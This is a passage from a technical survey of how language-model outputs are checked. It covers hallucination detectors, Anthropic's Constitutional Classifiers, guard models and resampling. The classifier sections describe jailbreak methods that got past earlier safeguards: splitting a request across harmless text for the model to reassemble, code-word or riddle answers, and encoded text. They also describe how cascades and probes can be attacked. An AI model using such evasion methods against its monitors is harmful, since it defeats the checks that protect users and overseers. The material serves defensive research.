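### Estimating the entropy from one answer

In 2024 Kossen and colleagues proposed training a probe to estimate semantic entropy from the generator's activations. The developer first samples several answers to each of many training questions and calculates their semantic entropy. The probe then learns which activation patterns go with high entropy. The trained probe needs only the activations from a single answer. Only operators who can read those activations can use this method, which rules out most customers of commercial models.

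Li, Fang and colleagues timed both methods on Llama-3.2-3B. Once the inputs were ready, semantic entropy took 74 milliseconds to score an answer and the probe took less than one. But with preparation included, processing up to 100 examples took 444 seconds for semantic entropy and 453 for the probe, because the probe's training also requires sampled answers. A service that handles many requests would save more time by using the probe than it spent on preparation.

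A probe that learns to predict entropy has the same weaknesses as entropy itself. If the model confidently repeats an error, the entropy is low, and an accurate probe will predict a low value.

### Current detection scores

OpenHalDet and HalluScan both measure AUROC, which is how often a method gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect method scores 100%. AUROC does not depend on a threshold.

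OpenHalDet covers 17 datasets, including trivia, summaries, mathematics, code and software tool use. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers by comparing them with reference answers. The methods that need samples drew five per question. The table shows average scores for four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For comparison, it includes two methods that need less computation. Perplexity measures how low a probability the generator assigned to the words of its own draft, and in self-evaluation the model judges whether its draft is correct.

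| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 62% | 60% | 59% | 58% |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 68% | 70% | 62% | 62% |
| SelfCheckGPT, similarity version | 69% | 72% | 59% | 60% |
| Semantic entropy probe | 64% | 78% | 62% | 69% |
| Perplexity | 66% | 73% | 65% | 69% |
| Self-evaluation | 67% | 70% | 72% | 71% |

The results do not strongly support generating five extra answers. Perplexity, which needs no extra answers, beat both versions of SelfCheckGPT on three of the four models. Self-evaluation, which needs one extra response, did much better than any of the sampling methods on the two Qwen models.

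The probe's results are harder to interpret because the benchmark gives conflicting accounts of how the probe was trained. The table of methods lists semantic entropy as the training signal, but in the detailed description, the probe learns directly from answers labelled right or wrong. If the detailed description is correct, the probe's advantage over semantic entropy does not show that it estimates entropy well.

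All of these figures may be somewhat too high. Li, Fang and colleagues used the test answers to decide whether a high score from a method meant more risk or less, which a live service has to decide in advance. A method that ranked answers backwards could therefore still get a figure above 50%.

Scores also depend on the setup. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, semantic entropy scored 71% in OpenHalDet, which used Llama-3.1-8B and five samples. Li, Dai and Li measured 78% on the same set with the older Llama-3-8B and nine samples.

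In HalluScan, Cherif tested smaller models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Four of them answered 150 questions each. The self-consistency method, which drew five samples and measured how far their claims overlapped, scored 64%. When Cherif sorted the answers by consistency, 73% of the least consistent eighth were wrong, but so were 36% of the most consistent eighth.

Semantic entropy scored only 53% after Cherif reversed its scores, which had originally ranked correct answers as slightly riskier than wrong ones. Cherif suggests that small models tend to repeat a popular misconception when they are wrong but phrase correct answers in different ways. The breakdown by subject does not fit this explanation well. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the unreversed scores did slightly better than guessing, at about 55%. They did much worse on multiple-choice science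 questions, at 30%, but only five of the 200 answers there were wrong.

Neither benchmark included the leading commercial models. The largest model in either was Llama-3.3-70B, which Li, Fang and colleagues ran on seven of their datasets. Semantic entropy scored between 57% and 73% on these, so a larger model alone did not make the method reliable.

### The same wrong answer every time

Comparing samples fails when the model makes the same mistake in all of them. To see how often this happens, Li, Dai and Li had Llama-3-8B-Instruct give ten answers to each of a set of questions from SQuAD, a dataset based on Wikipedia articles. For about 12% of the wrong answers, all ten outputs were identical. In one example, the question was what colour the Denver Broncos wore in Super Bowl 50. The correct answer is white, but every sample was "Orange", the team's usual colour.

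The semantic entropy of these answers is 0, so any threshold that caught them would also reject every correct answer. The true share of errors with zero entropy could be higher than 12%, because ten answers can mean the same thing without being worded identically. On the other hand, the software that graded the answers matched them against a reference answer and may have counted some correct ones as errors. The 12% figure comes from one model and one dataset and is not a general rate.

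Many other wrong answers vary a little between samples, but not enough to be flagged. Li, Dai and Li also set a threshold that let through 80% of the correct answers. It let through 30.3% of the wrong answers on SQuAD and 33.7% of those on NQ-Open, a set of real questions from Google users. An operator using this threshold would wrongly flag one correct answer in five and still miss about a third of the errors.

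OpenHalDet's scores also drop on questions where models are likely to have learned something false. The entailment version of SelfCheckGPT scored between 83% and 92% on TriviaQA with the four main models, but only 66% to 67% on TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA figures are less certain because the test set is small. For Llama-3.2-3B, it had 154 answers and the 95% confidence interval ran from 57% to 76%.

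The problem may be worse with larger models. On TriviaQA, the same version of SelfCheckGPT scored 92% with Llama-3.1-8B and 72% with Llama-3.3-70B. This would fit Tan and colleagues' finding that consistent errors persist as models grow. However, semantic entropy scored about the same with both models, at 71% and 70%.

Sampling more freely, the obvious remedy, made little difference in tests by Li, Dai and Li. They raised the temperature from 0.8 to 1.2 and drew twelve samples instead of nine. On SQuAD, semantic entropy's score changed by less than one percentage point for each of their three models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

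Instead, the researchers retrained the generator to vary its wording, using several paraphrases of the correct answer to each training question. They expected the samples to keep the same meaning when the model had learned the answer and to differ in meaning when it had not. After this training, the samples for the Super Bowl question were still wrong, but they now gave different answers, including silver and blue, crimson and gold, and black and gold. With the threshold set to pass 80% of correct answers, the share of errors missed fell from 30.3% to 22.4% on SQuAD and from 33.7% to 19.0% on NQ-Open.

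The training can make the answers worse. Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 69.3% to 60.8%. A second version, which rewarded a varied list of answers over a repetitive one, kept accuracy at 69.5% and improved detection about as much as the first. Operators can use either version only if they can retrain the generator.

### Errors that build on an earlier error

Long answers can contain consistent errors for another reason. Once a model has falsely written that a scientist won a certain prize, it may go on to describe the ceremony and the winning research. The model is now continuing a text that includes the invented prize, which makes some of these details much more likely than others.

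In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters write long factual answers to prompts on 401 topics. A Claude model with web search then extracted the claims and labelled each as supported or unsupported. Chakrabarti compared the semantic entropy of the first unsupported claim in a run with that of the unsupported claims directly after it.

The later claims had 28 to 34% lower entropy than the first ones, depending on the model. For the 8-billion-parameter model, average entropy fell from 0.255 to 0.167. Later claims also outnumbered first claims by nearly four to one (10,900 to 2,858), so the signal was weaker for most of the errors in these runs.

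The comparison covers only unsupported claims, so it doesn't show how many of them a given threshold would miss. Chakrabarti ran the models without their reasoning mode, and no human checked the labels. The study did not measure semantic entropy this way for models above 8 billion parameters.

The first invented claim is the most useful one for an operator to catch, because it has the strongest signal and others often follow. In answers by Qwen3-8B that mixed supported and unsupported claims, 29% of the claims that followed a supported one were unsupported, compared with 50% of those that followed an unsupported one. When a check flags one claim in a long draft, operators have good reason to distrust the next few as well, even if the samples agree on them.

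### Consistent harm and harmless variety

Agreement between samples doesn't show whether an answer is acceptable. A model may give the same accurate instructions for making a poison in every sample. It might also repeat Tessa's calorie targets, ignore a formatting instruction, or quote an outdated refund rule every time. Catching these faults requires comparing the answer with a standard, such as a policy or a source document.

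Disagreement can be equally misleading when a question has several good answers. Li, Dai and Li found that such questions lowered semantic entropy's scores on NQ-Open. One question was where hydrogen peroxide comes from in the body, and Llama-3-8B's draft correctly said that the body's cells produce it. The answers in the further samples included enzymes, neutrophils, phagocytes and "certain cells". Neutrophils are a type of phagocyte, and both are cells, so these answers are compatible. But they do not imply one another, and the software put them in separate groups. The resulting high entropy would have wrongly flagged the correct draft.

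Summaries are even harder to check, because two people can summarise the same article accurately and choose different points. In OpenHalDet, semantic entropy scored between 52% and 56% on XSum, little better than guessing. XSum is a set of news articles that the models had to summarise in one sentence. A user would expect samples of a poem or a list of gift ideas to vary, so a check that treats variety as a warning sign would mostly reject good drafts.

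## Using a second model as the judge

A second model can compare a draft with a written standard, so it can reject a dangerous recipe even if the first model would produce it in every sample. It also receives the draft as someone else's text, which avoids much of the leniency that models show when they judge text from their own turn. How much it catches depends on what its developers trained or instructed it to look for.

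### Prompted judges

The easiest second model to set up is a prompted judge, a general-purpose language model that receives the draft, a policy, and a question about the draft. The operator can change the standard just by editing the policy. The separate judge that Reddy and Reddy tested on dieting advice was of this kind.

By October 2026 several companies offered a cheaper alternative called decision models, such as TypeSafe's Jev and OpenAI's Decisions API. These answer a classification question with a score instead of a written verdict. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Husain and Saha (2026) warn that many people use the default threshold of 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task. If a model scores most bad drafts at about 0.3 and most good ones at 0.1, its scores separate the two groups well, but a threshold of 0.50 would let nearly all the bad drafts through.

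### Turning written rules into training data

A trained classifier also reads text, but its developer has adjusted its parameters using labelled examples of the fault. Because it does only one job, it can be much smaller than the generator. Anthropic has published unusually detailed accounts of its Constitutional Classifiers, which target universal jailbreaks. These are prompting strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all dangerous questions in a field such as chemical weapons. A trick that works for only one question is of little use to someone who needs help with every step of a long process.

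Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the first version. It starts from a set of written rules, the constitution. The rules list content that the classifier should stop, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals, and content that it should allow, such as explanations of school chemistry. The developers then turn these rules into labelled examples:

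1. A model without training to refuse writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another model removes any refusals that have slipped in.
3. Software creates variants by translating and paraphrasing the examples and adding known jailbreak techniques.
4. A model devises further attacks from descriptions of existing ones.
5. The developers add a large pool of ordinary, harmless text to keep false alarms down.

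Anthropic trained one classifier to read the prompt and another to read only the answer. When testers find a weakness, the developers can change the rules and generate new examples without collecting real ones.

### A score after every token

The output classifier has to work while the answer is streaming. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as an estimate exceeds the threshold.

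For training, each example has a label y, which is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The developers minimise

loss = Σ BCE(y, p(t)) + λL,

where p(t) is the estimate after token t and the sum runs over all tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. L is the classifier's error at predicting the next token, the ordinary task of a language model. Including it, with a weight of λ, discourages the classifier from fitting its examples too narrowly.

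A system can't take back a decision to stop, so the highest estimate so far matters more than the latest one. If the estimates are 0.02, 0.40 and 0.10, a threshold of 0.3 stops the answer at the second token. But training on the running maximum alone can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token in each answer affects the classifier's parameters. Sharma and colleagues therefore start training with the separate estimates and gradually shift to the maximum.

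Some harmful text can still reach the reader before the classifier stops an answer. To measure this, Sharma and colleagues cut off answers at the point where the system would have stopped them and had a language model judge the visible part. That part was harmful in 117 of about 10,000 jailbreak attempts, or 1.2%. In one round of testing, an error in the software around the classifier let up to 128 more tokens through after a flag, and one attack looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found the error.

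### What the 2025 version achieved and cost

The published results come from two different systems. Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial service.

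The updated version had a longer list of permitted content, new thresholds and smaller classifiers, and its rules covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The classifiers increased compute by 23.7%.

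The low refusal rate and the thousands of hours of human testing therefore come from different systems. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) makes this distinction and claims similar robustness for the updated version only on synthetic evaluations. Anthropic later reported that a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

Nearly all of the extra cost came from reading prompts. Sharma and colleagues based their estimate on Anthropic's prices and an average request of 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. The two classifiers cost the same per token, so on these figures the output classifier accounted for about 3% of the extra cost, or less than 1% of the cost of running the generator.

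The output classifier nevertheless added protection. On a sample of prompts from the contest, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against a model with only its safety training. Adding the prototype's input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

Sharma and colleagues also compared the updated classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a prompted judge. They tried it with instructions alone, with written reasoning before the verdict, and with 32 worked examples. The trained classifiers stopped more jailbreaks than any of these, caused fewer extra refusals, and cost less. For a narrow standard that rarely changes, training a classifier seems worth the effort.

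### Reusing the generator's own computation

A separate classifier that reads a conversation repeats much of the work the generator has already done. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested whether a monitor could reuse that work. They trained their monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons.

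One approach was to retrain only the generator's final layer. A language model is a stack of layers, each processing the output of the one before. The researchers kept the original model for writing answers and trained a second copy of its final layer to label prompts as harmful or not. This monitor slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25% to the compute needed to run the model. The monitor added only one layer's worth, which the researchers put at 4.25%. That figure is illustrative because Anthropic keeps the size and structure of its models confidential.

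The other approach was a linear probe. For each token, it multiplies the generator's activations by a fixed set of weights and adds up the results to give a score between 0 and 1. The average score over a long prompt is a poor guide, because a few dangerous lines hardly change it. The researchers got better results from a moving average,

m(t) = 0.5 s(t) + 0.5 m(t−1),

where s(t) is the score of token t and m starts at 0. The highest value of m becomes the score of the whole prompt. If four tokens score 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, m takes the values 0.05, 0.48, 0.69 and 0.39, and the prompt scores 0.69. A short dangerous passage can therefore raise the alarm even in a very long prompt. This probe performed better than a separate classifier costing 2% of the generator's compute and worse than one costing 9%, while adding almost no cost of its own.

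A cheap monitor can also decide which cases an expensive one sees, an arrangement known as a cascade. If the first stage costs c₁, the second costs c₂ and a share f of harmless cases goes on to the second, the average cost is

c₁ + f × c₂.

If a probe uses 0.1% of the generator's compute and passes 5% of cases to a second stage as large as the generator, the two stages together use 0.1% + 0.05 × 100%, or 5.1%, of the generator's compute. In the experiments, cascades of this kind cut compute more than tenfold without much loss of performance.

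These monitors read only prompts, so the results do not directly show how well the same methods would check drafts. More importantly, nobody had tried to defeat these monitors specifically. The human-written attacks in the test came from people who were targeting other classifiers on other Claude models and did not know about these methods. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues caution that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they sit inside the model that the attacker is manipulating. A cascade is also easier to attack because a prompt that gets past the weak first stage never reaches the strong one. *STACK*, an earlier study cited in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), showed that multi-stage pipelines remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them.

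### Why the 2026 version reads the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing found in the 2025 design. Some attackers got a request past the input classifier by scattering it through a long, harmless text and having the model put it back together. Others had the model answer in riddles or code words. The output classifier checked only the answer, so it had no basis for flagging an innocent word that stood for a dangerous chemical.

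Such disguises also make the model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. The loss varied so much, however, that attackers can probably find disguises that weaken the model less.

The researchers replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then follows the answer as the model writes it. Because it still has access to the prompt, it can connect a code word in the answer with its definition in the prompt. The piecemeal requests also become easier to recognise, because the model often reassembles them at the start of its answer.

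To compare the designs, Anthropic again paid people to attack them. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to a version of the older design, and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The rate fell by about half, but the exchange classifier needed 50% more compute.

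### How the cascade sets its thresholds

To save compute, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the main one. The smaller classifier sends the exchanges it flags to the main classifier instead of blocking them, so a false alarm at this stage uses some extra compute but doesn't block a good answer.

The researchers could therefore set the first threshold low enough for the smaller classifier to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier internal tests, even though this would send about 10% of all traffic to the main classifier. They based the second threshold on false alarms, setting it so that the main classifier, used alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

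The smaller classifier took about a third as much compute to run as the main one. If checking an exchange with the main classifier takes 1 unit of compute, checking 100 exchanges with the cascade takes 100 × ⅓ + 10 × 1, or about 43 units, instead of 100. The first stage uses more than three quarters of this, so it was the obvious place to save more.

### A probe in front of a classifier

In the final 2026 version, a linear probe replaces the smaller classifier. The researchers illustrate the reduction in computation with Google's open Gemma 3 models. A probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion.

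Training a probe to work on unfinished answers is difficult because the only labels available describe complete answers. If a harmful answer and a harmless one begin with the same paragraph, a loss that counts every token equally pushes the probe's score towards 0.5 throughout that paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful.

The researchers average the probe's raw score over 16 tokens so that a single odd token cannot trigger an alarm. They then weight the penalty at each position in proportion to exp(z), where z is the averaged score, so a position with z = 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with z = −3. As a result, the probe incurs almost no penalty for giving the shared paragraph a low score, but a large penalty for giving a harmless answer a high score.

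If the probe's score for an exchange exceeds the first threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as well. The system then combines the two scores:

z(final) = 0.55 z(probe) + 0.45 z(classifier).

Each z is a log-odds score, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the estimated probability of harm. For example, if the probe gives 0.9 and the classifier 0.2, their log-odds are 2.20 and −1.39. The combined score is 0.58, which corresponds to a probability of 0.64. A low classifier estimate can therefore outweigh a mildly high probe estimate, but a very high probe estimate can still keep the combined probability above 0.5.

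On a fixed set of about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, the probe alone did almost as well as the Haiku classifier, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two together did much better than either alone, because their errors overlap less than those of two text classifiers.

### Results of the 2026 version

The table compares the four designs that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested. Compute is relative to their version of the 2025 design.

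| Design | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The refusal rate for the final design comes from a shadow deployment, in which the system scored a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 requests without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the complete system would have refused 0.05%. Anthropic estimates that applying the system to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic would take roughly 1% more compute.

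Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from the original 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two figures come from different classifiers, rules and traffic. In the researchers' own comparison, the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the improvement was much smaller. The final design also refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones. The reduction in compute is much larger and does not depend on the 0.38% figure.

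The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no universal jailbreak. With the same number of queries, they would have found an average of 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities if the design were as vulnerable as the cascade of two classifiers, and 3.7 if it were as vulnerable as the older design. The single find is too little evidence to tell whether the final design is more robust than the cascade.

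The contest results may also understate what more determined attackers can do. No contestant found a universal jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers from the cascade of two classifiers, but expert testers outside the contest found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and considerable effort. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are harder to manipulate than its text. The contest provides some support for this, because contestants attacked a system that included a probe, but it did not test the probe alone.

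### Open guard models

Operators without their own classifier can download a guard model, which is a language model trained to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Most guard models have between 0.5 and 20 billion parameters. Some, such as Qwen3Guard and Meta's Llama Guard, use a fixed list of categories. Others, including YuFeng-XGuard, can take a policy from the operator at runtime.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 guard models on answers in English and Chinese. They collected 5,000 answers from four models, two of which had been altered to stop them refusing. Three larger models labelled the answers by majority vote, marking about 45% as unsafe. The best guard on this test, the 8-billion-parameter YuFeng-XGuard, missed 10.6% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 14.8% of the safe ones.

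That false alarm rate would be far too high for a checker that blocks ordinary traffic by itself. The rate could be lower in normal use, because the benchmark's safe answers include refusals of dangerous requests, which may be harder to classify than everyday text. Operators would have to measure the rate on their own traffic.

In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) reran 15 guards, including one they built, on the same hardware. The table shows seven models that appear in both studies, and its last three columns come from Oblakov and colleagues. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are unsafe with the share of unsafe answers that the guard flags, and a perfect guard scores 100%. Aegis-2.0 is a set of English examples from NVIDIA.

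| Guard model | Parameters | F1, TRACE answers | F1, Aegis-2.0 answers | Unsafe Russian answers missed | Typical time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 86% | 78% | 43% | 72 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 84% | 84% | 26% | 153 ms |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 billion | 82% | 77% | 49% | 17 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 82% | 82% | 39% | 37 ms |
| PolyGuard | 0.5 billion | 69% | 73% | 43% | 77 ms |
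| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 66% | 64% | 66% | 63 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 63% | 63% | 69% | 86 ms |

The models' ranking depends on the test. YuFeng-XGuard led on TRACE but trailed both versions of Qwen3Guard on Aegis-2.0, and it missed many more of the unsafe Russian answers than the larger Qwen3Guard did. The Russian figures are rough because the set contained only about 60 unsafe answers. Larger models did not always score higher. Llama Guard 4 was the largest model in the table and had the lowest scores, while the smallest Qwen3Guard model scored within about two points of the largest Qwen3Guard model on both English-language and mixed tests.

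Oblakov and colleagues gave the guards each answer without its prompt, while Wu and colleagues included the prompt. Anthropic's experience with code words suggests that a guard should see both the prompt and the answer. Even then, attacks that have the model work with encoded text defeated the best guards. On these attacks, YuFeng-XGuard's F1 for answers fell to 35%, and the 8-billion-parameter PolyGuard's fell to 30%.

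Guards are also poor at explaining their verdicts. Wu and colleagues asked the models that give explanations to identify the passage that made an answer safe or unsafe, then measured how much it overlapped with the passage annotators chose. The best score was 14%. An operator can use such a guard to reject a draft, but its explanation would be a weak basis for revising one.

### Faults that the rules leave out

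A narrow classifier can be accurate because it ignores most kinds of harmful content. For the chemical weapons classifiers, Sharma and colleagues deliberately listed requests for phishing scams, ransomware and counterfeit money among the content the classifiers should not flag. Flagging these requests would have blurred the boundary the classifier had to learn, because they are unrelated to chemistry. They are still harmful, so the operator needs another safeguard against them.

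General guard models cover more types of harm, but most check for content that would be dangerous or offensive in almost any setting. They would probably have passed Air Canada's refund answer and Tessa's calorie targets. A classifier trained on hate speech and weapons also isn't designed to catch a summary that leaves out the main point or an answer that ignores the user's instructions.

IBM trained its Granite Guardian models to detect invented or misleading claims as well as harmful content, according to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*. The models can also check whether an answer agrees with retrieved documents. Operators can add their own criteria and choose whether the model writes out its reasoning before giving a score.

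An operator can use this kind of guard to enforce its own policy, but the operator still has to anticipate the fault. A rule against calorie targets would not catch advice to skip meals, and comparing answers with a stored refund policy would not help if that policy were out of date.

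## Generating new drafts until one passes

In resampling, the system generates drafts until the checker approves one or the system reaches a limit, so the checker only has to approve or reject each draft. Watts and Sokol calculated how often this process still shows the user a bad draft and how much computation it takes, then tested their calculations on the mathematics and passcode tasks.

After a draft fails, the next one can pass only if it differs, which temperature 0 largely prevents. For use at temperature 0, *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with fixed rules, recommends telling the model what was wrong with its reply, which is a form of revision. It also recommends stopping after a set number of attempts or when the model repeats itself.

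### One check per draft

Suppose that a share b of all drafts is bad. The checker approves a share a_b of the bad drafts, which is its miss rate, and a share a_g of the good ones. The share of shown drafts that are bad is then

b·a_b / (b·a_b + (1 − b)·a_g).

The formula does not include the number of rounds because each new draft comes from the same prompt and goes through the same checker. A draft that passes in the tenth round is therefore as likely to be bad as one that passes in the first.

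In the mathematics task, b is 0.62. The user asks for the positive value of p for which the two roots of x² + px + 12 differ by exactly 1. The answer is 7, but in a scripted objection the user insists that it is 5. To measure the checker, Watts and Sokol had GPT-4o-mini judge each of its own replies 50 times. It was given the problem and the final answer but not the objection, so it was not under the same pressure to agree with the user. It approved wrong answers 20.6% of the time and right answers 72.9%.

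Out of 1,000 drafts, 620 are bad and 380 are good. The checker approves 128 of the bad drafts and 277 of the good ones, so about 32% of the 405 approved drafts are bad. Checking each draft once therefore roughly halves the share of wrong answers, from 62% to 32%, and further resampling does not reduce it further.

Since 40.5% of drafts pass, the system needs about 2.5 drafts on average. A check costs 29.3% as much as a draft, so an answer costs about 3.2 times as much (1.293/0.405) as it would without a checker.

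Before the check, the odds that a draft is bad are 62 to 38, or 1.63. To get the odds for an approved draft, multiply by a_b/a_g, the approval rate for bad drafts divided by the rate for good ones. Here that ratio is 0.28, which lowers the odds to 0.46. Any checker that approves good drafts more often than bad ones has a ratio below 1, so its approved drafts are less likely to be bad than unchecked ones.

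### What a higher limit on drafts achieves

Most services have to stop at some point and show a refusal or an apology instead. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the probability that the user receives a good answer within N drafts:

S_N = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

Here a is the probability that a single draft is good and passes, and s is the probability that it passes, whether or not it is good. The first factor, a/s, is the precision ceiling, the share of passing drafts that are good. The second factor, 1 − (1 − s)^N, is the probability that at least one of the N drafts passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. In the mathematics task, a is 0.277 and s is 0.405, so the precision ceiling is 68%.

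| Limit on drafts | Good answer shown | Bad answer shown | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 13% | 60% |
| 2 | 44% | 20% | 35% |
| 5 | 63% | 29% | 7% |
| 10 | 68% | 31% | 1% |
| None | 68% | 32% | 0% |

Raising the limit from one draft to ten more than doubles the number of both good and bad answers, so the user gets an answer more often but can trust it no more than before. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach the same result for systems that check each step of a task in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* Allowing more attempts only makes the system less likely to run out of them, and improving precision requires a different generator or checker.

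*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) measures the benefit of a checker as its precision minus the generator's accuracy. For the mathematics task, that is 68% minus 38%, or 30 percentage points. Resampling with this checker could raise accuracy on this prompt by at most that amount.

If the checker rarely passes bad drafts, a few extra drafts can help a lot. Iyengar shows that, compared with a checker that never misses a bad draft, the share of good answers falls by at most the average miss rate times the number of drafts. With a miss rate of 0.5% and eight drafts, this is at most 4 percentage points. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) evaluated resampling on programming tasks, where tests can serve as the checker. With eight attempts, a compressed coding model with 7 billion parameters came within 1.1 to 3.9 points of what a 32-billion-parameter model achieved in one. With more attempts,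 the gap largely disappeared on three of the four benchmarks. It remained on the fourth because the small model never produced a correct solution to some of the problems.

Long tasks need much higher precision if the system checks them step by step and builds each step on the last. Suppose a system should complete a 100-step task with no wrong steps 95% of the time. Even with unlimited retries, the share of wrong results among those that pass must be below 1 − 0.95^(1/100), or about 0.05%, at each step. Liu and colleagues derive this as a worst-case requirement, and a system that can repair earlier mistakes may need less precision.

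### Why later drafts deserve less trust

The ceiling applies to each prompt separately. Across all the prompts a service handles, which vary in difficulty, the share of bad answers can rise as the limit goes up.

Suppose a checker approves every good draft and 10% of bad ones. A service receives 1,000 easy prompts, for which 95% of drafts are good, and 1,000 hard ones, for which 5% are good. In the first round, 955 easy drafts pass, of which 5 are bad, and 145 hard drafts pass, of which 95 are bad. Users have then seen 1,100 answers, of which 100, or 9%, are bad. Nearly all the remaining prompts are hard, and 66% of the drafts that pass on hard prompts are bad. If the system keeps generating drafts until every prompt has an answer, the overall share of bad answers reaches 33%.

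Real tasks often mix problems a model can solve with problems it almost never solves. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, in 27% of attempts on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) makes the same point with a formula in which a passing solution is more likely to be wrong when the model's success rate on the problem is lower, regardless of the number of samples.

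Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already established the ceiling and measured this effect on code. They used two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, with the few tests that come with each task as the checker. They then used extended versions of both sets, with many more tests, to find which of the passing programs were correct. For HumanEval, they collected at least 200 programs per model and task.

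To find the best number of attempts, they scored a correct program as 1 and no answer as 0, and gave a wrong program that passed a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They shuffled the order of the programs 1,000 times and calculated the average reward for every limit up to 200 attempts. When the penalty was 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they show. When the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero, which means that the system should not answer at all. These results ignore the price of computing, so the limit is low only because later programs are more often wrong.

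Such limits follow from a simple calculation. If a good draft has a benefit of 1, a bad one does harm c, and a share q of passing drafts is good, then the average net benefit of showing a passing draft is q − c(1 − q). This is positive only if q is greater than c/(1 + c), which is 80% when c is 4. In the example above, 99% of passing drafts are good on easy prompts but only 34% on hard ones, so nearly everything after the first round or two does more harm than good. In Watts and Sokol's mathematics task, q is 68% with one check per draft, so when c is 4 it is best to generate no drafts at all.

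The low limits do not apply to every model. The share of wrong programs rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama-3.1-70B. It rose much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, and a higher limit was best for them, especially when mistakes did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their experiments cover only code, and newer models outperform all the ones they tested.

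### A new generator changes the checker's miss rate

Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models have lower ceilings because more of their programs that pass the basic tests are wrong. For some models, the ceiling was below GPT-4o's accuracy in a single attempt, so no amount of resampling with those tests would let them match it.

Iyengar's figures for the same programming tasks seem to show the opposite. Only 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the basic tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. The results differ because Iyengar divides by the number of wrong programs, while the other study divides by the number of programs that pass. GPT-4o writes few wrong programs, so they make up a small share of what passes, but they are more often close enough to correct to pass the basic tests.

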